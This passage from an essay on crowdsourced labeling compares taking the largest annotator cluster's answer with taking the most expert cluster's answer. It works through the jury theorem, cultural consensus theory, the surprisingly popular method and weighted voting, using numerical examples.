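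One of the two pictures contained 65 small human-shaped drawings, and workers were asked to count the humans. Tian and Zhu say that most workers answered 65, but the median answer was 60, so "most" must include people who only came close. A small group answered 0, presumably because they did not regard drawings as humans. The Multi-dimensional Wisdom of Crowds starts from a random guess, and in some runs it rated the small group as the reliable workers. In those runs it estimated 0 humans in this picture and about 24 apples in the other. Tian and Zhu's method always rates the larger group as more reliable. Using the ten workers it rated most reliable, they got 65 humans and 26 apples.

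The size assumption therefore prevents a small, unusual group from being mistaken for the most reliable one. The apples are better evidence of this than the drawings. Whether a drawing counts as a human depends on how one reads the question, and the reference answer of 65 was Tian and Zhu's own count. The number of apples doesn't depend on interpretation, and the workers whom the size assumption favoured came closer to it, although this result comes from a single picture.

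Tian and Zhu acknowledge that the assumption may fail if all the workers collude to cheat, or if a task is so hard that it misleads most of them towards the same wrong answer. They defend it by pointing out that crowdsourcing is meant to draw on the crowd and that earlier methods also trust the majority. These points explain why the assumption is common, but they don't show that it holds for a particular question. The jury theorem, the best-known argument for trusting majorities, has a similar exception for questions that mislead most voters.

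The sky task may contain such a question. Tian and Zhu report that a large group of workers said that space seen from the Moon was not sky, or that a glowing blue ice ceiling in a cave was sky. The view from the Moon may be the alien sky that, according to Jin and Zhu, novices tended to miss. If the workers who said it was not sky were the largest group, taking their answer would give the wrong label.

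Like the Dawid-Skene model, the formula penalises people who consistently apply a rare standard. If workers split 300 to 102 in the same way on every task, members of the larger group are estimated as about three times as reliable as the others, even if nobody makes a mistake. An organiser using the formula could never discover that the smaller group was more reliable, because it calculates reliability from group size.

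### How recruitment changes the largest group

The size of each cluster depends on who did the task. Different pay, working hours or language requirements could attract different people, and a different cluster could then be the largest even if no one changed their mind.

Quality checks can have the same effect. Jin and colleagues describe worker filtering as the main quality-control method on crowdsourcing platforms. Workers first take a quiz of questions with known answers, and organisers hide similar questions in the task. The organisers remove workers who do badly on the hidden questions, typically along with all their answers. This works well against careless workers, but on a partly subjective question the "known" answer may be just one of the correct ones.

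Suppose that 60% of applicants have a lenient standard of fashion and 40% a strict one. The quiz has ten questions with a pass mark of eight, and the expected answers to two of them are correct only by the strict standard. Each applicant answers by their own standard 90% of the time. About 93% of the strict applicants pass, but only about 50% of the lenient ones. The strict cluster therefore makes up 55% of the workforce, so two contestable questions have reversed the majority before labeling starts.

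Payment can distort the answers of those who remain. Some schemes use output agreement, which pays a worker when her answer matches that of another worker chosen at random. If 60% of her colleagues are strict, a lenient worker will be paid for 60% of the disputed pictures by giving the strict answer and for 40% by giving her own. Jin and colleagues cite a result by Waggoner and Chen that a more general version of this scheme can at best lead workers to report what they understand in common. The largest group may then include people who are only guessing what others will say.

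Organisers can correct some recruitment effects by reweighting. They choose a target population, such as the future users of a system, and weight each annotator so that the sample matches that population in age or other known traits. Suppose that 160 of 200 annotators are under 35, but only 40% of the target population is. If 70% of the younger annotators and 30% of the older ones are strict, the strict cluster makes up 62% of the sample. Giving each younger annotator a weight of 0.5 and each older one a weight of 3 reduces the strict cluster's share to 46%, and the lenient cluster becomes the largest.

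This correction depends on 40 older people. If the model wrongly put three of the lenient ones in the strict cluster, the strict share would rise to 50.5% and the result would switch back. Weighting also does not change the clusters, so if there were too few older annotators for the model to detect a standard they share, giving them more weight would not reveal it.

Reweighting works only if the older annotators judge as other people their age would. People over 35 who label pictures online for a few cents may differ from others of their age in ways that affect their judgement. Reweighting also cannot represent a group with no annotators. Age may also have little to do with the disagreement, as Ivey and colleagues found for many disputes about offensive language.

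Statistics can't determine which population to match. For a system that checks photographs against a school's dress code, annotators' answers could be weighted to match pupils, parents or teachers, and each population might have a different largest cluster. Whether a cluster's size gives it a right to decide depends on democratic arguments about numbers. On a question of fact, a perfectly weighted sample would still give the wrong answer if most of the population were mistaken, for example if most people would deny that the view from the Moon shows sky.

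## Taking the answer of the most expert group

If most people would be wrong about the view from the Moon, an organiser might prefer the answer of those who know better. The expert-cluster strategy takes the answer of the cluster with the highest average expertise score.

Jin and Zhu suggest that, for both partly and purely subjective questions, this strategy might help reveal a minority of expert workers whose preferences differ from those of a less expert majority. Including purely subjective questions is odd, because they have no wrong options for expertise to rule out. The suggestion is more plausible for partly subjective questions, since training in design, for example, probably shapes both taste and perception.

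However, their model doesn't include such a link. It draws each annotator's preferences and expertise independently, so the expected average expertise is the same for every cluster before any responses are seen. The responses may still show a difference between clusters. To act on it, an organiser needs reason to think that the scores measure knowledge and that the difference isn't due to chance.

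### What the expertise score measures

In the model, expertise affects only how reliably an annotator gives the answer she perceives as correct, and no reference answer appears in the calculation. On a yes-or-no question, each response pushes her score up or down by an amount proportional to

(2q − 1) × f(1 − f) / P

where q is the probability that her preference gives to the answer she chose, f is her chance of reporting what she perceives, and P is the overall probability of her response. The push is upwards if her preference favours the answer (q above 0.5) and downwards if it doesn't. If q is exactly 0.5, the response has no effect.

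A high average can therefore mean that a cluster's members apply their standard consistently, whether or not the standard is a good one. The formula also gives careful members higher scores when the model can predict their cluster's answers confidently. If a standard is too subtle for the model to capture well, q stays near 0.5, and equally careful members keep scores close to the starting value.

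*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) describes a hypothetical case in which the most consistent grades carry no information about quality. Students grade essays by quality, writing style or length. Those who judge quality rate 70% of good essays and 30% of bad ones as good. Those who judge writing style are right about whether it is good 90% of the time, and those who judge length, which is unrelated to quality in this example, are always right about it. Two students who judge quality agree on 58% of essays, compared with 82% for two who judge writing style and 100% for two who judge length. If the students formed clusters according to what they judged, the expert-cluster strategy would probably grade the essays by length.

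A defender of the score could reply that consistency is often evidence of skill. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) describes a study by Boster, who led Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name the kinds of manioc growing there. When he repeated the test, the informants who had agreed most with others also agreed most with their own earlier answers. Boster concluded that agreement indicated knowledge. This makes sense, since people who can't tell the plants apart have to guess, and their guesses change between tests.

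The reply works for manioc because it is hard to name the plants consistently without knowing them. But anyone can consistently sort essays by length, and annotators who share a misconception, such as the one about vitamin D and fractures, also give consistent answers.

Expertise scores are more informative within a cluster than between clusters. When two annotators share a standard, the one who follows it more consistently is probably more careful or more skilled. The expert-cluster strategy relies on comparing clusters, and one cluster may be more consistent than another simply because its standard is easier to apply.

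### Small clusters and lucky averages

Averages also vary by chance, especially in small clusters. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's average and the average of the population it came from. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.5 for a cluster of 4 members and 0.1 for a cluster of 100.

If three clusters with 4, 100 and 100 members are drawn from equally expert populations, the cluster of 4 will have the highest average expertise about 46% of the time, and each of the others about 27%. The small cluster will have the lowest average just as often as the highest, but the strategy uses only the highest. With one cluster of 100 and five clusters of 4, one of the small clusters will have the highest average about 96% of the time. Even if the population behind a cluster of 100 is 0.3 points more expert, a single cluster of 4 will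 have a higher average about 28% of the time.

Some of the spread in scores reflects real differences between annotators. Four people with a high average may be unusually careful, but careful people can turn up in any cluster, so their carefulness would be weak evidence that experts tend to hold their standard.

The rest of the spread is measurement error. Workers in the adult-content task averaged about 12 answers each. Even if the model were given the answer a worker perceived as correct each time, and she gave that answer 80% of the time, her score after 12 answers would have a standard error of about 0.7 points.

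Statisticians usually deal with this through shrinkage, which pulls an estimate towards an overall average, and pulls harder when there is less evidence. Jin and Zhu's model already shrinks individual scores, because it assumes that expertise follows a bell curve and penalises scores far from the mean. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1, the score of the worker with 12 answers keeps about two thirds of its distance from the mean. The score of a similar worker with 58 answers, the average in the fashion task, keeps about 90%. The expert-cluster strategy then takes a plain average of these scores within each cluster, without adjusting for the number of members.

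An organiser could shrink the cluster averages as well:

adjusted average = overall mean + n / (n + s²/t²) × (cluster average − overall mean)

Here n is the number of members, s is the standard deviation of scores within a cluster, and t is the standard deviation of the clusters' true averages. If s = 1 and t = 0.3, a cluster of 4 keeps 26% of its lead over the mean, and a cluster of 100 keeps 90%. If the smaller cluster averages 0.6 points above the mean and the larger one 0.2 points, their adjusted leads are 0.16 and 0.18, so the larger cluster's answer is chosen.

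This protects the organiser from lucky averages, but it also makes small groups that really are expert less likely to win, and those are the groups Jin and Zhu hoped to reveal. In this example, the 4 members would need to average 0.68 points above the mean to win. The outcome also depends on t, which is hard to estimate from only three or four clusters.

### Whether the Moon has a sky

Jin and Zhu comment that experts, unlike novices, recognise the picture of an extraterrestrial sky and find the question objective. They infer this from the model's estimates and the picture, and don't report testing what any of the workers knew.

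If the picture shows the view from the Moon, a worker might say it contains no sky for one of two reasons. She may not realise that the black area is what an astronaut would see when looking up, in which case telling her should change her answer. Or she may know this but believe that a sky needs air. Astronomers speak of the lunar sky, but this only shows how they use the word.

To find out why workers disagree, an organiser could ask them to describe the picture without using the word "sky". If they agree about everything in it and still choose different labels, they disagree about the definition of sky. The purpose of the labels then matters more than anyone's knowledge of space. The view from the Moon might count as sky in an archive of space photographs but not in a tool for brightening holiday pictures. The workers who mistook the glowing blue ice of a cave ceiling for sky are wrong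 under either definition.

The example gives the expert-cluster strategy little support, even if the novices were ignorant. The model rated the picture as low in subjectivity, so the clusters probably perceived the same answer, and both strategies would produce the same label. The strategies can differ only when the model treats a disagreement as one of preference. If the novices' ignorance were widespread and consistent enough for the model to treat it as a preference, the model would score them as accurate by their own standard, and their cluster might even have the highest average expertise.

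### Test questions and credentials

An organiser who distrusts the scores can look for expertise in other ways, such as using test questions and assuming that people who do well on them will also judge well where the answer is unknown. A test on fabrics could show who sees clothes accurately, but the people with the best results might still disagree about fashion. Kong and Schoenebeck point out that such checks are expensive. They may even be impossible where opinions are very subjective, as in grading essays, or personal, as in describing a visit to a restaurant.

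Organisations without records of past performance often rely on experience, reputation, or what people say about their own or their colleagues' expertise. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) write in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* that the links between these signs and accuracy are often poorly understood and depend on the context.

A group chosen for its credentials can also be more accurate than laypeople and still give the wrong answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals and laypeople to estimate the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. The professionals were better at telling cheap works from expensive ones. But when a work cost $100,000, the average professional had only a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, and their majority vote did so 10% of the time.

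Prelec and colleagues explain that people who don't recognise a work may reasonably assume that it is cheap, since expensive works are rare. A vote counts that shared assumption once for every voter who makes it. Even with the most expert group, an organiser could therefore get worse answers from a vote than from one member chosen at random.

### Inferring competence from agreement

Cultural consensus theory needs neither credentials nor test questions. Romney and colleagues developed it for anthropologists who know neither the answers to their questions nor which informants know them. In their model, each informant knows the answer to a question with some probability, called her competence, and otherwise guesses evenly among the L options. Two informants with competences D₁ and D₂ then give the same response with probability

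P(match) = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / L

Three informants are enough to work out everyone's competence. Suppose that, on true-or-false questions, A and B agree 86% of the time, A and C 68%, and B and C 66%. Solving the equation for each pair gives the product of their competences: 0.72, 0.36 and 0.32. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives 0.81, which is the square of A's competence. So A has a competence of 0.9, B of 0.8 and C of 0.4. The method then estimates the correct answers by giving more weight to the more competent informants.

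Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences they inferred from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with those they calculated from the correct answers. The method recovered every correct answer except the one about the star of *Spartacus*, where it returned the majority's mistaken belief that the star was Burton.

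McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, applied a later version to seven studies with 220 participants, including ones on state capitals, art prices and skin lesions. Inferred competence correlated with accuracy at 0.74. However, this version also estimates each person's tendency to answer "true", which is useful only if "true" means the same kind of thing in every question. When they reversed the coding of half the questions, its answers were no better than chance in four of the studies.

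The theory assumes that one set of correct answers applies to all informants, and Romney and colleagues exclude idiosyncratic preferences. They check the assumption by testing whether a single factor accounts for most of the agreement. The assumption should fail this check if annotators form clusters with different standards.

*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) builds on a version of cultural consensus theory that allows several cultures, each with its own answers. Each respondent belongs to one culture, and her competence measures how close her judgements come to that culture's answers. On questions of equal difficulty, doubling her competence halves her typical error. Like Jin and Zhu's expertise score, competence compares a respondent with her own group. A culture with higher average competence therefore follows its own consensus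 more closely, but that consensus may be no better than another culture's.

In *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, Gürkan and Suchow (2024) analysed 62 survey answers about AI from each of 2,105 American adults and found four cultures, with 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 members. The smallest culture was consistently the most positive about AI, and the culture of 218 was the most negative. If the smallest culture also had the highest average competence, an organiser using the expert-cluster strategy would treat its views as correct, even though the high scores would mean only that its members answered alike.

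Kurvers and colleagues use a simpler measure: how often a person makes the same yes-or-no decisions as other people. If errors are independent, someone who is right with probability p agrees with a colleague who is right with probability r in pr + (1 − p)(1 − r) of cases. When the colleague is right 70% of the time, a person with 90% accuracy agrees with the colleague 66% of the time, and a person with 60% accuracy agrees 54% of the time. When the colleague is right only 40% of the time, the more accurate person agrees less often, 42% of the time compared with 48%. Similarity to others therefore indicates accuracy only if people are right more often than not.

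This condition held in all four datasets that Kurvers and colleagues examined. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was 0.56 for 101 radiologists reading mammograms, 0.83 for 40 dermatologists diagnosing skin lesions, and 0.84 for both the 90 forecasters of political events and the 99 people comparing city sizes. Good judges gave similar answers, while poor judges went wrong in many different ways. But on the cases that most people got wrong, high similarity did not go with high accuracy.

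Kurvers and colleagues also warn that similarity can fail to predict accuracy when decisions are correlated differently in different subgroups, even if average accuracy is above one half. This may well apply to annotators with different standards. Measuring similarity across all annotators would favour the largest cluster, as Tian and Zhu's reliability measure does. Measuring it within each cluster would avoid this, but comparing clusters would again favour the standard that is easiest to apply.

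### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Prelec and colleagues devised a method that can choose a minority's answer without first identifying the minority's members. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than the average prediction.

One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said "yes", although the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said "yes" expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said "no" expected to be in the minority. The average predicted vote for "yes" was therefore higher than the actual vote, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

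Asking people how confident they are would not have been enough. Prelec and colleagues show this with a model of two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which it is not, and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In the model, people know how the vote would probably split if the answer were yes and if it were no, but not which answer is true. For Philadelphia, 95% would vote yes if it were the capital and 67% if it were not. A yes voter who is 67% sure therefore predicts that 0.67 × 95% + 0.33 × 67%, or about 86%, will vote yes. For Columbia, the corresponding shares are 67% and 17%.

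| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels, so any method that uses only these must give both the same answer and get one wrong. The predictions differ, so a method that also uses them can tell the questions apart.

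Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21% less often than the majority answer. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for a set of general-knowledge questions. On most of the general-knowledge questions, people predicted a nearly even split, so the method could overturn few majorities. In the art study, the method lowered the share of votes needed to class a work as expensive from 50% to about 25%.

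The method depends on what the participants know, so it can't correct an error that the available evidence supports. It also requires asking annotators an extra question, so an organiser who has already collected ordinary labels would have to go back to them to use it.

### When there is no fact to check

Prelec and colleagues recommend their method for claims that nobody can verify, such as how history would have gone under another policy, and for judgements of artistic merit. Their proof that the method works assumes that one answer is correct, which may be true even when nobody can verify it. But a question of taste may have no correct answer, so the method's result may mean very little there.

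In an experiment that McCoy and Prelec cite for another purpose, about half of the students said they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". These students predicted that 61% of others would agree to do the same, while the students who refused predicted that 30% would. The average prediction was about 46%, slightly below the actual share, so agreeing to wear the sign is the surprisingly popular answer. The students slightly underestimated each other's willingness, but that doesn't make wearing the sign the correct choice.

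On questions of taste, methods based on agreement still measure how well a person knows her community's standard. *Cultural consensus theory*, a guide to the method, describes its results as the "culturally appropriate or correct answers". The two are practically the same for the names of manioc plants, but in fashion a community's answer may be appropriate without being the only correct one. An organiser who has already decided whose standard to use can use the method to find the people who know it best, but the method gives no reason to choose one community's standard over another's.

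Test questions and credentials can still show who is better at ruling out wrong options. Using expertise to choose among the remaining options requires an argument that training improves a person's taste or moral judgement as well as her perception.

Even on a question of taste, an organiser can check people's predictions of how others will answer. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that people with more expertise know what people with less expertise believe. Someone who knows that Maine is the US state closest to Africa also knows that most people will guess Florida.

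An organiser could therefore ask strict and lenient fashion judges to predict each other's answers. If only the strict judges can do this well, they may be noticing distinctions that the lenient ones miss. But they may just be more familiar with the lenient standard, especially if it is more common, so the organiser would have to show the lenient judges examples of strict judgements and test them again. If both groups can then predict each other equally well, they probably differ in taste, and expertise gives no reason to prefer either answer.

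## When each strategy gives the better answer

When a question has only one right answer, the expert group will find it more often than the largest group if its members' greater reliability outweighs their smaller number. When a question has several correct answers, a group can apply its own standard perfectly and still give an answer that most users reject.

### The jury theorem

The jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, concerns people voting on two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability p of choosing the correct option, p is above one half, and one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number of voters n, that chance is

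P(majority right) = sum over all k above n/2 of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n voters are right.

If seven annotators are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.710. For three experts who are each right 80% of the time, again with independent errors, that probability is 0.896.

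The larger group can catch up by adding annotators, but only slowly. Fifteen annotators reach 0.787, 25 reach 0.846 and 37 reach 0.892. The larger group passes the three experts only when it has 39 annotators, at 0.898. Since most crowdsourced questions get three to five answers, a few real experts have a big advantage on questions of fact.

When p is below one half, the theorem's result reverses, and adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. In Prelec and colleagues' model of the Philadelphia question, each voter has a 33% chance of being right, so the majority vote of seven voters has a 17% chance.

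The assumptions also imply that an organiser can judge how reliable an answer is from the size of the majority. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, a unanimous vote by the seven annotators would be right 94% of the time and a four-to-three vote only 60%. Lee and Lee (2017), in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, found that this relationship took many different forms across nine domains. An organiser therefore needs some questions with known answers from the same task before treating a large majority as a sign of accuracy.

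### Weighting votes by accuracy

An organiser who knows how accurate the annotators are doesn't have to choose between the two groups. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that, for two options and independent errors, the best rule is a weighted vote in which each person's vote has the weight

log(p / (1 − p))

This rule also assumes the two answers are equally likely beforehand. Each person's weight is the logarithm of the odds that they are right, so adding weights is equivalent to multiplying odds. The Dawid-Skene method similarly multiplies probabilities when it combines answers.

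An expert who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and an annotator who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1. If three experts say yes, the odds in favour of yes are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. If ten ordinary annotators say no, the odds in favour of no are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so yes is the better answer. With eleven, the odds in favour of no rise to about 86 to 1, and no becomes the better answer. An annotator who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

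The table shows what happens if three such experts and seven ordinary annotators all judge the same question.

| Rule | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Majority of the seven | 0.710 |
| Equal votes for all ten, with ties broken at random | 0.849 |
| Majority of the three experts | 0.896 |
| Weighted vote of all ten | 0.904 |

Following only the three experts is almost as accurate as the best possible rule. Under that best rule, the seven other annotators change the result only when the experts split two to one and at least six of the seven agree with the lone expert. Giving all ten annotators an equal vote is less accurate than ignoring the seven, even though each of them is right more often than not.

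Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014), in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, derive an approximate rule that adding an equally weighted vote improves a group if the new person's margin above 50% accuracy is at least half the group's average margin. The experts' margin is 30 points, so a newcomer needs about 15, and an ordinary annotator has only 10. In another of their examples, the best person is right 80% of the time and each further person's margin is 2% smaller than the previous person's. The best crowd then has 61 members, and a crowd of thousands does worse than its best member alone, although nobody in it is worse than chance.

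Correct weights would make it unnecessary to exclude anyone, because a nearly useless vote would count for almost nothing. But one weight per person may not be enough. *Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types* (Mandal, Kong and colleagues, 2023) considers two types of task and workers whose accuracy depends on the type. In the extreme case, everyone is right 80% of the time on one type and 20% on the other, so any fixed set of weights that gives good answers on the first type gives bad ones on the second. The paper proposes sorting the tasks by type before estimating anyone's accuracy, which improved the labels on most of the datasets tested. A cluster's average expertise score is also a single number, so it could hide that its members know a lot about clothes but little about astronomy.

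### Shared errors

The figures so far assume that people make mistakes independently. That assumption is least plausible within a cluster, whose members may answer alike because they had the same training or read the same guide.

Imagine nine annotators, each right 60% of the time, who learned the task from three teachers. The three pupils of each teacher always give the same answer. The nine votes are then really three, and the majority is right with probability 0.648 instead of 0.733. A standard formula in statistics generalises this:

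effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between two people's errors. Each annotator in the example has two colleagues whose errors match hers perfectly and six whose errors are unrelated to hers, so r is 2/8, or 0.25. The formula then gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.25) = 3. If r stays at 0.25, the effective number stays below four however many annotators the organiser hires.

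The formula describes how precisely a group's average vote is known, so it is only a guide to how often the majority is right. The same correlation would arise if all nine shared a single guess on a quarter of the questions and judged the other questions independently. Their majority would then be right with probability 0.700, even though the effective number of votes would still be three.

Experts share errors too. Olsson and Loveday (2015), in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, list studies that found positively correlated judgements among sports forecasters, sales managers and intensive-care doctors. This is probably because experts have similar information and education. They also mention the routine, often unnecessary removal of children's tonsils until the 1960s as a case of doctors copying one another. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) gives a more recent example, in which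 US households, on average, predicted the rise in inflation of 2021 and 2022, while central bankers and other experts played it down. This is one episode picked out afterwards, but the experts' agreement clearly wasn't good evidence that they were right.

If the three experts in the earlier example always gave the same answer, they would be right 80% of the time instead of 89.6%, and matching them would take 17 independent ordinary annotators instead of 39. An organiser comparing two groups therefore needs to know each group's size, its accuracy and how its members' errors are related.

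### Experiments with small selected crowds

Several researchers have tested whether a few people with good records give better answers than the whole group. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) used two collections of numerical judgements. One contained about 31,700 laboratory estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, from nearly 1,400 people in 40 datasets. The other contained about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists of six US economic indicators, made between 1969 and 2009.

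For each new question, they ranked people by accuracy on either the previous question or all earlier ones. They then compared the whole crowd's average, the top-ranked person's answer, and the average of the top few. The table gives each method's error as a percentage of the average individual's error, so lower is better. The figures for small crowds are averages over groups of two to ten people.

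| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole crowd | 63 | 79 |
| Best person on the last question | 88 | 85 |
| Best person over all earlier questions | 75 | 90 |
| Small crowd, by the last question | 66 | 74 |
| Small crowd, by all earlier questions | 58 | 76 |

Small crowds clearly beat the single best person in all four comparisons, but their advantage over the whole crowd is less certain. Only the difference for economists chosen by their last forecast was statistically significant, and laboratory crowds chosen the same way did slightly worse than the whole crowd. Group size also mattered. In the laboratory data, no small crowd beat the whole crowd when members were chosen by the last question alone, but groups of seven did when members were chosen on a longer record. Olsson and Loveday report that the version published in 2014 recommends taking the top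 five.

Goldstein and colleagues tested selection on a much larger crowd of 61,635 fantasy soccer managers. These managers pick teams of real footballers and earn points based on how the footballers perform. Each week, a manager names one footballer as captain, whose points count double, and the researchers treated this choice as a vote. They predicted each manager's skill from how long the manager had played the game and how well they had done in earlier seasons. They then calculated how many points the most popular captain among the top-ranked managers would have earned over the 2012/13 season.

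The whole crowd's choices earned about 280 points, compared with 212 for a manager picked at random. Every group of top managers, up to the top 10,000, earned more than 300, although 93% of those 10,000 managers did not do so individually. These groups overlap heavily and the test covers one season of 38 weeks, so the results for different group sizes provide little more evidence than a single result would.

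A random group of about 30 managers earned roughly as much as all 61,635. This result would be expected if many managers made the same mistakes, perhaps because they followed the same football news. It looks like the limit on effective votes in practice, and suggests that an organiser with a large cluster would gain little by making it larger.

All these judgements concern quantities or events that the researchers could later check. The researchers also selected individuals by their past accuracy, whereas the expert-cluster strategy selects a whole cluster by a score that measures consistency with the cluster's own standard. The experiments therefore support using a small group of proven experts on questions of fact, but they do not support the expert-cluster strategy itself.

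### When the expertise estimates are wrong

A good record can be luck. Mannes and colleagues describe the economist Sung Won Sohn, who was the most accurate of roughly 50 forecasters in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey for the second half of 2005. In the next six months, his forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

In another experiment, 80 students relied on 11 economists to forecast an interest rate in 24 successive periods and were paid for accuracy. Half of the students could pick either one economist or the average of all 11, and they picked one economist 80% of the time. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have done by averaging everyone each time, which would have given an average error of 0.48. Always following the six best economists of the last period, the most accurate small group, would have lowered the error only to 0.46. Following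 the best three would have given 0.47, and following the best two would have raised the error to 0.51.

Credentials may be a poor substitute for a record of accuracy. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016), DellaVigna and Pope asked academics, students and online workers to forecast the results of a behavioural experiment. According to the blog post *SSC Journal Club*, the academics did somewhat better than the online workers, but full professors did no better than PhD students.

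Olsson and Loveday compared ten ways of selecting a small crowd, using surveys of professional forecasters in the United States and the euro zone between 1999 and 2013. Each of their 30 trials combined a region, a period, a forecast horizon and an indicator (growth, inflation or unemployment). The best method started with the whole crowd and repeatedly removed the person whose absence most improved the average. Its squared error was 26% lower than the whole crowd's. Ranking people by their accuracy over the last year cut the error by 16%, but ranking them by their entire record gave no improvement.

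The worst method did 22% worse than the whole crowd. It used Budescu and Chen's measure from *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, which scores each person by how much worse the crowd would do without her. Olsson and Loveday estimated these contributions from a single quarter, kept the strongest contributors, and weighted them by their contributions. When they weighted the same people equally instead, the error was 22% lower than the whole crowd's. The contribution-weighted version still beat the whole crowd in 80% of trials, so its poor average comes from a few large failures. A quarter's data seems to have been enough to identify useful people but too little to measure how much better one was than another.

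This agrees with the finding that equal weights give less variable estimates than weights fitted by ordinary regression, which *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, by Huang, Broomell and Golman, attributes to Davis-Stober and colleagues. The logarithmic weights are optimal only if the accuracy estimates are correct. An annotator whose true accuracy is 80% should get a weight of 1.39, but if a lucky run raises her estimated accuracy to 99%, she gets 4.60 and can outvote three equally accurate colleagues.

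An organiser can do better by following a supposed expert group even without being sure that its members are experts. In the earlier example, a group of three is right with probability 0.896 if its members are experts, but only 0.648 if they are as accurate as everyone else. The seven ordinary annotators are right with probability 0.710, so following the three is better if the chance that they are experts exceeds (0.710 − 0.648) / (0.896 − 0.648), or 25%. This low threshold may explain why rough selection of experts often works on questions of fact. The threshold is higher when the experts also have a different standard from most users.

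### Adding a second standard

Now suppose the seven ordinary annotators represent the large cluster and the three experts represent the expert cluster, and each cluster has its own standard of fashion. Judged by its own cluster's standard, the large cluster's vote is correct with probability 0.710 and the expert cluster's with probability 0.896. Among the people who will use the labels, 70% share the large cluster's standard and 30% share the expert cluster's. Every question has two options. The two standards require different answers on a share s of the questions and the same answer on the rest.

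Taking the large cluster's answer has these effects:

1. On questions where the standards agree, the answer satisfies everyone with probability 0.710 and no one otherwise.
2. On questions where they differ, the answer satisfies the 70% when the cluster is correct by its own standard. When the cluster makes a mistake, it gives the answer that the other 30% want. The expected share of satisfied users is 0.7 × 0.710 + 0.3 × 0.290 = 0.584.
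3. Over all questions, the share is 0.710 × (1 − s) + 0.584 × s = 0.710 − 0.126s.

The expert cluster's share is 0.896 on questions where the standards agree and 0.3 × 0.896 + 0.7 × 0.104 = 0.342 on questions where they differ. If the standards differ on a fraction s of questions, the cluster's overall share is 0.896 × (1 − s) + 0.342 × s = 0.896 − 0.554s.

The expert-cluster strategy starts 0.186 ahead and loses 0.428 more than the majority-cluster strategy as s goes from 0 to 1. The two are therefore equal when s = 0.186 / 0.428, or about 0.43, where each satisfies about 66% of users. The expert-cluster strategy satisfies more users if the standards differ on less than about 43% of questions, and the majority-cluster strategy does above that.

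The crossing point depends heavily on the assumptions. If the experts are right 70% of the time instead of 80%, their vote is correct with probability 0.784 and the crossing point falls to 0.27. The table gives the crossing point for other divisions of users.

| Users who share the large cluster's standard | Crossing with experts at 0.8 | Crossing with experts at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.61 | 0.43 |
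| 70% | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.16 |

If users are evenly divided, the more accurate cluster is the better choice at every value of s below 1. If the large cluster has 39 independent annotators on each question instead of seven, it is at least as accurate as the experts and is the better choice at every value of s. Shared errors change the value of s at which the two strategies do equally well. That value falls to 0.31 if the three experts always answer alike, and rises to 0.53 if the seven ordinary votes are only as informative as three independent ones.

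With more than two options, a cluster's mistake may not be the answer the other users want. If mistakes never satisfy anyone, the crossing moves only from 0.43 to 0.45, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on mistakes that happen to satisfy other users.

Uncertainty about who the experts are matters more. On questions of fact, following the three possible experts is worthwhile if there is at least a 25% chance that they are real experts. If the standards differ on a fifth of the questions, the required chance rises to 44%, because the organiser gives up the answers most users want for a gain in accuracy that may not exist.

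An organiser has to estimate s to use this comparison, but the raw disagreement between clusters is a poor estimate. Even if the two standards never differed, mistakes alone would make the seven and the three give different answers on 33% of questions, compared with 48% at the crossing point. With 100 questions, chance could move the observed figure by about five points, an error of about 0.15 in s. A model like Jin and Zhu's can give a better estimate if it separates preference from error well.

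Counting satisfied users rests on the moral assumption that every unsatisfied user is an equal loss, whoever she is and whatever the label is for. Whether that is right depends on what could entitle a group to decide. If each of the 30% counted as much as three of the others, perhaps because a wrong label harms them more, they would hold 56% of the total weight. The expert-cluster strategy would then be better at every value of s, even though the annotators and their answers were the same.

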